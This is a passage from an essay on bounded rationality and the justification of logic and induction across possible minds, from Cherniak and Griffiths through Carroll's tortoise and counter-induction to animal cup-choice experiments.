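This makes recall fast, but people miss connections between subjects. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds leave clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means bacteria are not growing there. Cherniak suggested that they had filed the first fact under laboratory contamination and the second under theory, so they never asked whether moulds release something that stops bacteria. A man who lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty makes the same kind of mistake. He knows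 that flames ignite petrol, but he is thinking of the match as a source of light.

No filing system avoids such failures. Large files take too long to search, and small ones make it more likely that the belief a person needs is in another file. This also helps to explain why a careful author believes that her own book contains a mistake. That belief would be absurd if the book made only one statement. But nobody can check a very large set of beliefs for consistency, so she loses little by admitting that hers contains an error.

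Other minds could strike the balance differently. A creature that had few beliefs and could search them quickly might check them all, and one with other interests would have reason to group its beliefs in other ways. Cherniak required only that a rational creature make some of the inferences that would be useful to it and remove some of its inconsistencies. *The Universality of Logic* objects that every rational creature has certain logical abilities, so none could find the inferences that rely on them too difficult. Modus ponens, which Oza thinks every thinker has to follow, would be an obvious candidate for such an inference. Both sides think a limited mind must make some inferences, but they disagree about which ones it can do without.

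### The best program for a given machine

If perfect logic is out of reach, a mind needs another target. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine can run would do better, on average, in the same surroundings. In symbols, the best program for machine M in environment E is

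the program p, among those M can run, for which V(p, M, E) is highest

where V is the average success of M when it runs p. Slow thinking lowers V, because the world changes while the machine works. Russell and Subramanian showed how to find such programs efficiently for one class of simple agents.

In an invented example, two foragers have a minute of daylight left to sort mushrooms. Each mushroom sorted correctly earns one point and each mistake loses three. A glance takes one second and is right 80 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.2 points per mushroom. A full inspection is right 95 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.8 points per mushroom, but it takes one forager ten seconds and the other two.

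| | Glancing | Inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| Slow forager | 60 mushrooms, 12 points | 6 mushrooms, 4.8 points |
| Fast forager | 60 mushrooms, 12 points | 30 mushrooms, 24 points |

The slow forager should glance and the fast one should inspect. They will sometimes disagree about the same mushroom, and then one of them is wrong, but neither would do better by copying the other's method. They differ in procedure but are scored by the same points. Bounded optimality doesn't excuse every quick mistake. And if the slow forager insisted on inspecting, it would be reasoning badly given the brain it has.

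### What human limits explain

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths applies this way of thinking to the human mind as a whole. He traces much of what seems distinctive about human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication.

| Human limit | What people do about it | Whether AI systems share it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a million hours of experience | Start with strong expectations, so that a few examples are enough | Often not, because they can train on many lifetimes of data |
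| One brain of fixed capacity | Break problems into parts and reuse old solutions | In part, because engineers can add processors, though never without limit |
| No way to copy one brain's contents into another | Use language, teaching and institutions | Often not, because engineers can copy what one system has learnt into another |

Griffiths used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to show how much data an AI system can learn from. Its training text would take one person more than 5,000 years of nonstop speech to say aloud. But an AI system does face the human limit on time when little data exists, as in parts of cosmology, or when it has to learn a new user's habits quickly. Copies of a model that cooperate only by sending each other text also face a limit on communication. A space probe with little power and a slow radio link to Earth would face all three limits. Truth tables are a problem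 for every machine, because the number of rows doubles with each added variable and soon becomes too large to check.

The Rubik's cube shows how strongly computation affects method. A computer search established that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position, but the shortest solutions follow so little pattern that a list of them would be gigantic. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, but they need to learn only a few dozen to a few hundred sequences, which fit in a booklet. Both methods solve the cube, and which is better depends on whether it matters more to save moves or memory.

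Griffiths describes the choice of how to think as a problem in its own right, which he calls rational metareasoning. A mind should prefer the computation for which

expected value of the action it would then choose − cost of the computation

is highest. If more thought would raise the value of a decision from 5 to 7, it is worth doing only if it costs less than 2.

A group can also approximate Bayesian inference when its members can't do so individually. Suppose somebody picks a coin at random from a fair one and a two-headed one. In a group of 100 people, 50 think the coin is fair and 50 think it has two heads. It lands heads, which is twice as likely if it is two-headed. Now 100 newcomers each adopt the opinion of someone in the first group, and are twice as likely to pick any given person who thought the coin had two heads as any given person who thought it was fair. About 67 newcomers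 will think the coin is two-headed, matching the 2/3 probability that Bayes' rule gives, even though nobody has calculated it. Computer scientists call this method a particle filter, and Griffiths suggests that culture may work in a similar way, provided people tend to learn from those whose ideas have fitted the evidence.

### Reasoning as a way of arguing

Griffiths acknowledges that all vertebrates share the limits he describes, so those limits alone can't explain why only humans write proofs. One proposal is that explicit reasoning comes from the way people talk to each other.

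In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use "inference" for any process that draws new beliefs from old ones. Most inference is unconscious. They keep "reasoning" for cases where someone consciously considers the premises as reasons for the conclusion. In their view, people evolved this ability mainly to persuade others and to assess others' attempts to persuade them. People rely heavily on what others tell them, and speakers may be lying or mistaken. A listener who can assess an argument can accept a surprising claim from someone she doesn't wholly trust. Even if beliefs could be copied directly from one brain to another, the recipient would still need a way to assess them, because a copied belief can be false.

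If they are right, people should reason best in discussion, and should look mainly for arguments on their own side while judging other people's arguments more fairly. Much of the evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. About 10 per cent of people working alone get this right, and many choose E and 4. In experiments where groups discussed the puzzle, about 80 per cent got it right.

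A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the answer. But if each of five members had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding it, and the group always accepted it once someone had, only about 41 per cent of groups would succeed. Discussion seems to do more than spread one member's solution. In transcripts, most people changed their minds only after an argument had convinced them, and some groups found the answer even though no member had it at the start.

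Motivation also affects how people reason. In a 2002 experiment, some participants chose cards to test a rule that attributed an unwelcome trait to everyone in their own group. More than half chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of people who had less reason to want the rule to fail. So people can look for counterexamples when they dislike a claim. This is a problem for the common view that people neglect counterexamples because their working memory is too small, since an unwelcome rule takes up as much memory as a welcome one.

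These experiments show how reasoning works now, but they are weaker evidence about why it evolved. An ability that first helped people plan alone might still work better in groups, because people see others' mistakes more easily than their own. Some critics accept that reasoning began as argument but think it later also became a tool for private reflection.

The theory predicts that a person's reasoning, when she thinks alone, will often strengthen the opinion she started with. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime, which used almost identical methods but reached opposite results. Each side judged the study that contradicted its view to be much worse. A species that never communicated could still infer where its food was, but on this theory it would be unlikely to have evolved the habit of giving reasons. An engineer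 could still build a solitary machine that checked its own reasons, because the theory is about how humans acquired the ability, not what the ability requires.

### The prover and the sceptic

In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes makes the narrower claim that a good deductive proof needs more than true premises that guarantee a true conclusion. Someone could state the axioms of arithmetic and then jump straight to Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. This argument has no counterexample, but it would convince nobody.

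Dutilh Novaes (2015), in *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, explains such requirements by imagining a conversation in which Prover wants to establish a conclusion and Sceptic tries to stop her. Each move Sceptic may make corresponds to a feature of deduction.

| Sceptic's move | Feature of deduction | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a premise for the sake of argument | Reasoners set aside what they believe about the premises | Sceptic grants "heads or tails" and "not heads" without looking under the table |
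| Offer a counterexample | Every step must preserve truth | Sceptic looks for a case where both premises are true and the coin is not tails up, and finds none |
| Ask for a clearer explanation | Steps must be small enough to follow | Sceptic asks why ruling out heads leaves only tails |

If no step has a counterexample, Prover wins no matter what Sceptic knows or says. The two also cooperate, since both want to find out whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

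Written proofs have only one voice, and Dutilh Novaes gives a historical explanation for this. She draws on research suggesting that ancient Greek mathematicians developed deductive proof in a culture of public debate. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates works through how to double the area of a square in conversation with another person, whereas in Euclid's *Elements* the writer has to foresee objections and answer them on the page. According to Stovall's *Deduction as a dialogical device*, she follows this history through Aristotle and the formal disputations at medieval universities, and treats deduction as a cultural rather than a genetic adaptation. Mercier and Sperber's theory instead concerns an evolved ability that people everywhere should have.

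Psychology gives some support to Dutilh Novaes's claim that setting one's beliefs aside takes training. The argument "All cows are blue, and everything blue is made of stone, so all cows are made of stone" is valid, but she notes that people who haven't studied logic often object to calling it good. Even when experimenters ask only about validity, participants tend to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones. These findings don't show that the training has to come from debate.

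A reader of the 2015 summary asked whether its account was about where proofs came from or what they are. If it is about origins, it needs more historical evidence, and modern mathematics might have moved away from those origins. If it is about what proofs are, it seems false, since a proof is not literally a conversation. Dutilh Novaes answered that a proof "is and is not a dialogue", because the method still imposes Sceptic's demands even though Sceptic no longer speaks.

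The game explains well why anybody would insist on steps without counterexamples, but whether a step has a counterexample doesn't depend on the players. Sceptic loses the argument about the coin because the premises can't both be true and the conclusion false, and he would lose it to a Prover from another planet too. The rules do leave some room for variety. French uses them in *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism* to defend the view that more than one logic is correct, since rules of inference reflect the rules of a kind of discussion. An intuitionist Sceptic would refuse to grant "p or not p" in general, but players who had agreed on that rule could still check together who had won.

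On this account, a mind that had never argued with anyone might draw excellent conclusions from what it believed, yet see no point in reasoning from premises it thought false. It would also have little reason to break its reasoning into small steps that a listener could follow. A mind with an enormous memory might find very large steps obvious. A trained mathematician can work alone because she has learnt to act as both speaker and listener.

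### Minsky's case that aliens would think like us

Griffiths expects minds with different limits to think differently. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky stressed that every mind has some limits, and concluded that aliens would think much as people do. He called his arguments "very weak" in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), but they are among the most specific on the subject.

Minsky's economic argument is that every problem-solver needs certain ideas because its space, time and materials are limited. It needs the idea of a thing to keep track of materials and the space they fill, and the idea of a goal to decide how to use its time. He thought these ideas were easy to evolve and that no alternative to them was.

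"Sparseness" is his name for a pattern he found among simple processes: if two of them produce similar results, the results will tend to be identical. Minsky came to this idea through an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They began to work through all possible Turing machines, starting with the smallest. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that moves along a tape one square at a time, with a fixed list of rules for what to write and where to move. Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input and most repeated the same steps in a circle. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, which was to make a string of symbols longer by one, again and again. Two rules are enough for this:

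- If the square contains a 1, move right.
- If the square is blank, write a 1 and move right.

Starting from 11, this machine produces 111, then 1111, and so on. Minsky saw this as the beginnings of arithmetic. Evolution also produces simple combinations first, so he expected any evolving mind to find this kind of counting long before it found an alternative.

Minsky added that arithmetic is very hard to alter. If someone declares that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 plus 5 must equal 3. His conclusion that anything resembling arithmetic is either exactly arithmetic or unthinkably complicated is too strong, because the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2, is simple, useful and different. But nobody can use clock arithmetic to keep track of a large flock of sheep. An alien that counted separate things would need ordinary whole numbers and would get the same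 totals as we do.

The experiment covered only a small sample of machines. In one common format there are 64 machines with a single internal state, 20,736 with two and nearly 17 million with three. A different format could also change which machines come first, just as the choice of reference machine changed which of Solomonoff's programs were short. Larger machines are far more varied. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes one with 7,918 states, built by his student Adam Yedidia, whose behaviour nobody can settle from the usual axioms of set theory if certain reasonable assumptions about consistency hold. Minsky accepted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated ideas have many variants.

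Logic may also be simple in this sense. Wolfram (2018), in *Logic, Explainability and the Future of Understanding*, recalls finding in 2000 a single axiom for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", after showing that nothing simpler would do. If p·q means "not both p and q", the axiom is

((p·q)·r)·(p·((p·r)·p)) = r

However, Wolfram was looking for the shortest set of axioms for a logic that people already knew. Minsky's search is better evidence of what an alien might discover by chance, because he had not set out to find counting.

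Neither search found an object, a cause or a goal. A machine that lengthens a string has nothing to count and no goal. Minsky said he would discuss only arithmetic, and he merely suspected that the other ideas were similar, so the case for them rests on economics.

That case is weaker for subgoals than it looks. Minsky expected intelligent aliens to use subgoals because they break hard problems into easier ones. Griffiths replies that minds need subgoals because their computation is limited, and that a mind with enough computation could plan all the way to the end. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see what each move was for. The programs chose those moves for a small expected advantage many steps later. Since no physical mind has unlimited computation, Minsky is probably right that subgoals will be common. But a powerful mind might need them only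 for problems far harder than ours, and people might not recognise the ones it used.

Minsky also considered a mind that sees a whole scene at once, as a steady flow, without dividing it into things. By the same arithmetic as the truth table, a scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ subsets of features, about a quadrillion. He argued that a mind that treated every combination as new would never see the same thing twice, so it could never learn from experience. Dividing the scene into objects also lets a mind apply all its machinery to each part in turn. Minsky objected to the speculation that brains store memories like holograms, because two holograms match only if the entire scenes are almost identical.

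This is a strong argument that any learner must ignore most combinations of features, but not that the ones it keeps must correspond to objects. The being in the giant planet's atmosphere could group its sensations by warmth and direction, and image classifiers learn partly from faint patterns that aren't part of any object a person would pick out. The evidence that neural networks come to share some of their groupings gives Minsky a little more support, but those networks learnt from pictures that people took, usually of objects.

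## Whether a standard of reason can be justified to a mind that does not share it

Minsky's arguments give some reason to expect an alien to share a few human ideas, but they don't help with an alien that doesn't. Suppose it believes that a coin landed heads or tails, and that it did not land heads, but never concludes that it landed tails. Anyone who wants to show the alien its mistake must give it an argument, and the alien must then draw a conclusion from that argument.

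### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, imagined a listener of this sort. Achilles has caught up with the Tortoise and is sitting on its back with a notebook. The Tortoise dictates a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

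The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

1. Achilles asks it to accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, once he has written this down as a further premise, C.
2. Achilles says that it must now accept Z, because if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, as premise D.
3. Achilles says that logic now leaves it no choice, because if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise has him write that down as premise E.

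Months later, the notebook contains 1,001 steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more. Abeles and Moktefi report in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017) that the dialogue drew no replies in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers but never infers Z from them. Adding another premise can't fix this, because it only gives the Tortoise one more thing to accept. Similarly, a formal system with infinitely many axioms but no rules of inference can prove nothing except its axioms. A and B imply Z without C, so Achilles was wrong to agree, near the start, that somebody who accepts A and B but not C is under no logical necessity to accept Z.

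A mind that reasons must therefore have some habit of drawing conclusions, which is different from believing that those conclusions follow. A student who can recite a rule but never applies it needs practice, and reciting a second rule about the first won't help. So a mind must already follow at least one rule before it can learn anything from an argument.

### Defending a rule by using it

If every mind has to start with rules it wasn't argued into, it may have no good reason to trust them. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, takes modus ponens as his test case and considers an obvious defence of it. Suppose that "p" and "if p then q" are both true. By the truth table for "if", q is true whenever both of those are true. The defence concludes that q is true, but that last step is itself an instance of modus ponens.

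The philosopher Richard Braithwaite distinguished two kinds of circular argument in 1953, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains. A premise-circular argument lists its conclusion among its premises, so it can "prove" anything. A rule-circular argument, such as the defence of modus ponens, does not assume its conclusion but uses the rule it is meant to justify.

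Boghossian finds no better alternative to rule-circular justification. Nobody has explained how a person could just see that a rule never fails. People who say they can't conceive of an exception are usually making a quick deduction, for example that a married bachelor would be both married and unmarried. Quine's proposal to test logic by experience is circular too, as Maddy pointed out. So if rule-circular defences are worthless, nobody is justified in believing that modus ponens works. Boghossian argues that nobody would then be entitled to use it either, or to believe anything derived with it, including this sceptical conclusion. He infers that some rule-circular arguments must be good.

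Arguments that use a rule to justify that same rule can't all be good, because someone could defend a bad rule the same way. The logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" with two rules: from A, infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B", infer B. Someone who accepted both could go from "the coin is round" to "the coin is round tonk the Moon is cheese", and then to "the Moon is cheese". They could also use tonk's rules to argue that those rules are valid.

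Boghossian excludes tonk by requiring that a rule help to give a word its meaning. On his view, people mean what they do by "if" because they reason with it in certain ways, modus ponens among them. Without that habit they could not even believe that modus ponens is valid, so he thinks they are entitled to the habit before they have defended it. Tonk's rules cannot give it a meaning, because when A is true and B is false, the first would make "A tonk B" true and the second would make it false.

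One objection is that people seem able to understand "if" and still reject modus ponens. Before the 1980 American election, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, and another Republican, John Anderson, was far behind. The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that people then had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But they had no reason to believe that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because it would have been Carter. McGee may be wrong that this is an exception to modus ponens, but he plainly knows what "if" means. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that a thinker can't be required to have a non-circular justification for every rule, including the rules used in those justifications, but they deny that meaning can ultimately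 justify the basic rules.

Even if Boghossian is right, his defence would not convince the Tortoise or anyone else who doubts modus ponens, as he says himself. He calls such a justification "non-suasive", meaning that it gives a person who uses the rule good reason to trust the rule but cannot persuade a sceptic. Dogramaci explains in *Knowledge of Validity* that supporters of rule-circular justification don't recommend using it against sceptics. In *Blind Reasoning*, a debate with Timothy Williamson, Boghossian describes the most basic deductions as "blind but blameless".

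### A mind that expects the opposite

The problem is worse with induction, where a rival rule is easy to describe. In one example, two foragers have each eaten twenty safe white mushrooms. The first expects the next one to be safe, while the second expects it to be poisonous because the last twenty were safe. When the first points out that the second's predictions have nearly always been wrong, the second agrees and, by the same rule, expects his next prediction to be right.

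Expecting a reversal is sometimes sensible. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, describes an urn from which somebody has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every possible proportion of red balls seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. But if the urn began with ten balls of each colour and nobody put the drawn balls back, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the chance is 7/11. A person who knows this has extra evidence about the urn, while the counter-inductive forager has no such evidence about mushrooms. Yudkowsky imagines counter-inductive minds answering "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep methods that never work.

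The philosopher Max Black argued in 1958 that induction can support itself without assuming its conclusion. His rule was that if most cases examined in a wide variety of conditions have had some feature, the next case probably will too. The rule has usually succeeded in a wide variety of conditions, so by the same rule it will probably succeed next time. Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, replied with a counter-inductive rule, which changes "will" to "will not". Counter-induction has usually failed in a wide variety of conditions, so by its own rule it will probably succeed next time. The two arguments have the same form and start from the same facts. Salmon compared this to a crystal gazer who consults his ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and also sees in it that science will soon start to fail.

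Black replied that a self-supporting argument cannot help a rule that people already have independent grounds to reject. Salmon asked what would happen if nobody had noticed those grounds. Black did not offer his self-supporting argument for induction as an answer to Hume, and he accepted that it would not impress anyone who distrusted all induction. He thought it could only strengthen a rule that people already considered fairly good, and Salmon doubted that Black had shown how anyone could reach that judgment.

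The two rules do differ in one way that the exchange leaves out.

| Record so far | What induction predicts for itself | What counter-induction predicts for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | It will be right next time | It will be wrong next time |
| Mostly wrong | It will be wrong next time | It will be right next time |

If an inductive mind's predictions kept failing, its own rule would give it a reason to stop trusting that rule. A counter-inductive mind's rule would give it such a reason only if its predictions started to come true. This seems a serious flaw in a method, but the second forager can accept every line of the table without being troubled by it.

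The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article defends Black's kind of argument by treating an established way of reasoning as acceptable until someone shows that it is faulty. On this view, induction faces no serious objection, while counter-induction has a long record of false conclusions. This is a fair account of why people who use induction may keep using it. But a record of false conclusions is a reason to expect a method to fail in future only for someone who already assumes that past patterns will continue, and the second forager doesn't assume this.

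He may still share her deductive logic, which can show that some versions of his method contradict themselves. Suppose that 60 per cent of the mushrooms in a wood are white, 30 per cent brown and 10 per cent red. An inductive forager estimates the long-run share of each colour by its share so far. A counter-inductive forager gives higher estimates to rarer colours. The simplest way is to subtract each share from 100, but this gives 40, 70 and 90 per cent, which add up to 200. Before Black's 1958 paper, Salmon (1957) had noted in *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* that Black's version of the method led to a contradiction, but that consistent versions exist. In this example, halving the three estimates to 20, 35 and 45 per cent makes them consistent.

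| | White | Brown | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| True long-run share | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Inductive estimate approaches | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Counter-inductive estimate approaches | 20% | 35% | 45% |

If a colour's share settles at p, the counter-inductive estimate settles at (1 − p) ÷ 2, which equals p only when p is one third. So unless the three colours are equally common, his estimates will never settle on the true shares, while hers will. The proof is deductive and doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so he can check it himself.

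Salmon called this kind of justification "vindication", a term he took from Herbert Feigl, because it shows that a method suits an aim without deriving the method from a more basic rule. It applies to the second forager only if he wants accurate long-run estimates and believes that the shares will settle. If he cares only about the next mushroom, Salmon's proof gives him no reason to change his mind about it. Meta-induction, which gives more weight to methods with better records, also has a non-circular defence, but that defence too concerns total error over many rounds.

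### Minds that no argument moves

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues in another essay, *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He wanted to discourage the hope that any sufficiently advanced AI would discover the right morality for itself, but his argument applies to every subject. A mind is a physical system. Suppose that one of its transistors goes to +3 volts when it accepts a certain argument. No law of physics forbids building a nearly identical system with an extra part, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little grey man under a trapdoor, that sets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment, so that the system does not accept the argument. Yudkowsky concludes that being compelling "is not a property of arguments", since it depends on the mind that hears them.

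Yudkowsky also argues that if a mind takes up to a trillion bits to describe, a claim about all such minds has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. This number proves less than it seems to, because some claims are true of every one of these minds, for instance that it takes no more than a trillion bits to describe. If Willert is right that a being which acknowledges no laws of logic isn't judging anything, then some of the systems Yudkowsky counts would be machines that output "no" rather than minds that reject an argument.

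The grey man shows that no argument moves every system an engineer could build. This does not show that no standard is correct for every mind. An engineer can also build a calculator that displays 5 for 2 + 2. No argument would change its output, but two and two would still be four. Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true applies to machines as well as to people. Yudkowsky does not draw the relativist conclusion either. He says that validity and justification can't come from an argument that would persuade every possible mind, or from a chain of reasons that begins from nothing. Removing every assumption from a mind to produce a perfectly neutral judge would leave something like a rock, which can't judge anything.

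In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky suggests using all of one's present abilities to examine those same abilities. He trusts induction because it has worked, and because he can explain why it would work in a simple universe and how natural selection could have produced a brain that uses it. He admits that this reasoning goes in a loop, but he contrasts it with a sheet of paper on which somebody has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing connects the sheet with helium, so it could only be right by coincidence. His loop at least includes an explanation of how a brain could come to be right.

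Yudkowsky relies on common sense to tell a good loop from a bad one, and a more exact test is hard to find. One possible test is whether the loop could have produced evidence against the method it examines. This rules out the sheet of paper, and also a driver who doesn't know whether her petrol gauge works, reads it every day, believes each reading, and concludes from the resulting perfect record that the gauge is accurate. But it doesn't rule out counter-induction, because by that method's own rule, its success would count as evidence against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* surveys the attempts to separate good circles from bad ones and concludes that none is completely satisfactory.

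### Nagel and Field on what it means to call a rule justified

In *The Last Word*, Nagel argued that relativists, like biological critics of logic, have to use the reasoning they criticise. Suppose a relativist claims that rules of reasoning are correct only for those who accept them. If she means that this is true whatever rules people accept, she is relying on at least one piece of reasoning that she takes to hold for everybody. If she means only that it is true by her own rules, people with other rules have no reason to take her claim seriously.

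Nagel also believed, as Boghossian notes, that when a person reasons well, anyone following her reasoning should be able to see that she is right. But the Tortoise followed Achilles' reasoning for months without being convinced. Boghossian therefore keeps Nagel's claim that a good reason is good for everyone, but drops the claim that everyone could be brought to see it. Ichikawa, in *Circularity and Objective Rational Norms*, likewise argues that some norms are correct even where every argument for them would beg the question.

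Hartry Field's 2000 essay *Apriority as an Evaluative Notion* denies that there is a fact about whether a rule is reasonable. On his account, a person who calls a rule reasonable is expressing approval of it, much as she might of a plan. The approval isn't arbitrary, since people value rules that they expect to lead them to the truth. Field can therefore call counter-induction a bad rule without finding a neutral fact that makes it bad.

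Boghossian attacks the philosopher Allan Gibbard's similar view. He imagines a man who believes that a spaceship behind a comet is coming to collect him. If the man lacks evidence, or has misapplied rules he shares with everyone else, others can reasonably ask him to defer to their reasoning. But if his basic rules are different, and no fact makes one set of rules better than another, others can only disapprove of his rules and tell him to change them, and he can do the same to them. Boghossian thinks they have then lost the right to call his belief unjustified.

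He admits that believing in such facts wouldn't help anyone to persuade the man. He and Field therefore differ only in what each may think about a mind like the second forager's, since neither has anything more to say to it. They would also agree about what happens when someone eats the mushroom. The two foragers have made opposite predictions about it, and once the eater falls ill or doesn't, both will agree about whose prediction was right, though they will disagree about what that means for the next mushroom. As long as both foragers want true predictions, they share a standard and differ only in procedure.

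Field's approach would be harder to apply to implication than to justification. Suppose that "A and B imply Z" only expressed approval of a general norm that permits inferences of a certain form. A person would have to work out what follows from the norm to find out whether it permits this particular inference. Boghossian concludes that the account presupposes facts about implication it was supposed to replace. Quine had used the same reasoning against the idea that logic is true by convention. The problem also resembles the one Achilles ran into when he tried to turn a rule into a premise.

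### Where self-refutation arguments stop

Nagel's argument does show that someone who claims that no argument ever gives anyone a reason to believe anything can't consistently offer an argument as a reason to believe her claim. If she says that every belief is as well justified as every other, she has to accept that her view is no better justified than the belief that she is wrong.

However, it applies only to people who argue. The second forager can go on picking mushrooms without claiming anything about reason, and Husserl had found that he couldn't force a thorough relativist to give in either. And a method nobody can do without may still be unreliable. For example, people can test their memory only by remembering how the tests came out, as Frank Ramsey observed in the 1920s, but their memories can still be wrong.

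The argument also defends only the principles that a critic has to use. It is hard to argue against anything without using modus ponens or treating a contradiction as a sign of error. But intuitionists argue against the law of excluded middle without relying on it, so they don't refute themselves. Hume also didn't refute himself when he attacked induction, because his main argument was deductive and did not need the future to resemble the past. A counter-inductive mind that was good at deduction could follow Hume's argument and agree with it.

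## Evidence from animals, infants, people with language loss and other cultures

Unlike Carroll's tortoise, which accepts every premise but never draws the conclusion, a dog imagined by the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus in the third century BC seems to draw one without persuasion. The dog chases a rabbit to a place where the path splits into three. It sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing it. Rowlands writes in *Animals Are More Rational Than You Think* that the dog seems to reason: A or B or C; not A; not B; so C.

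*Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot?* (Pepperberg, Gray and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2001 experiment that gave real dogs a similar problem. An experimenter carried a toy behind three barriers in turn and came out empty-handed, though the toy was not actually behind any of them. A searcher who reasons by elimination should hurry to the last barrier after finding nothing behind the first two. Five-year-old children did speed up, but the dogs slowed down.

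The dogs may have become less confident of finding the toy. If a dog starts with four equally likely possibilities, that the toy is behind the first barrier, the second, the third or none of them, it should give the next barrier a chance of 1/3 after one failure and 1/2 after two. But its confidence that the toy is behind none of them should rise by the same amount, which is a good reason to stop running. Chrysippus's dog could skip the last sniff only if it was sure that the rabbit had taken one of the three paths.

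### What choosing the other cup shows

Most of the research uses cups. In a test that the psychologist Josep Call introduced in 2004, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen, then shows the animal that one cup is empty. Apes, monkeys, parrots, ravens and dogs have all chosen the other cup, and so have children from about 17 months. Dogs tend to pass only when nobody is near the cups. If someone is there, they watch that person's face for help.

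An animal that takes the other cup may be reasoning "A or B; not A; so B", but simpler processes lead to the same choice:

- It avoids a cup it has seen empty and takes whatever is left.
- It treats each cup as a place where the food may be, crosses out the empty one and tries the other, which is still only a "maybe".
- It guesses a cup, treats the guess as a fact, and changes it if that cup turns out to be empty.

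Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed the guessing process as a "minimal model" of how young children and other animals deal with possibilities. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (Jones and Call, 2025) reviews the evidence for and against each process. Call has ruled out the possibility that apes merely avoid empty cups. He hid food in one of a pair of cups, left a single cup untouched beside them, and removed one of the pair. The apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair to the untouched cup when the removed cup was empty, but had no preference when it contained the food. Apes that only avoided empty cups would have had no preference in either case.

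Tests with more cups help to separate the other explanations. In the three-cup test, the experimenter hides one treat in a single cup and another in one of a pair, so only the single cup is certain to contain a treat. In the four-cup test, which Shilpa Mody and Carey published in 2016, the experimenter hides one treat in each of two pairs of cups, then shows that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must then contain a treat, while each cup in the second pair has a 50 per cent chance of containing one.

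A subject that only rules out the empty cup has three possible cups left and should choose the certain cup a third of the time. A subject that treats guesses as facts settles on one cup in each pair and should choose the certain cup half the time. The table compares these predictions with results from Pepperberg and colleagues and from Jones and Call.

| | Chose the certain cup, three-cup test | Chose the certain cup, four-cup test |
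|---|---|---|
| Prediction: all remaining cups are maybes | 33% | 33% |
| Prediction: guesses count as facts | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction: reasoning by elimination | 100% | 100% |
| Children aged two and a half | 47% | 36% |
| Children aged three | 60% | 58% |
| Children aged five | 72% | 76% |
| Chimpanzees (Engelmann's study, 2023) | 51% | 48% |
| Griffin, a Grey parrot | 88% | 90% |

Griffin's scores are the most surprising. He can name objects and colours in English but knows no word for "or" or "not", yet he chose the right cup in 43 of 48 four-cup trials. He might have learnt to pick the cup next to the empty one, so Pepperberg and colleagues added eight trials. They hid a single nut in one pair of cups and showed him an empty cup from the other pair. He never picked the cup next to the empty one, and he chose a cup from the pair with the nut six times. In another eight trials, they put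 a nut in the pair with the empty cup and a sweet that he loved in the other pair. In five of these, he gave up the certain nut for an even chance of the sweet.

Griffin is only one bird, and he had failed earlier versions of the four-cup test, when he had an injured foot and a preference for green cups. Pepperberg and colleagues also suggest how he could have passed without thinking in sentences. He may keep a mental picture of each pair and cross out the empty cup, without a mental symbol for "or". If so, only his procedure differs from that of a person who works through the premises in words, because the correct answer is the same for both.

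### Half of "or"

The experimenter can also reveal a cup that contains food. Since each pair holds only one treat, the other cup in that pair must be empty, so the subject should switch to the other pair. This tests whether the subject understands exclusive "or", meaning "one or the other but not both".

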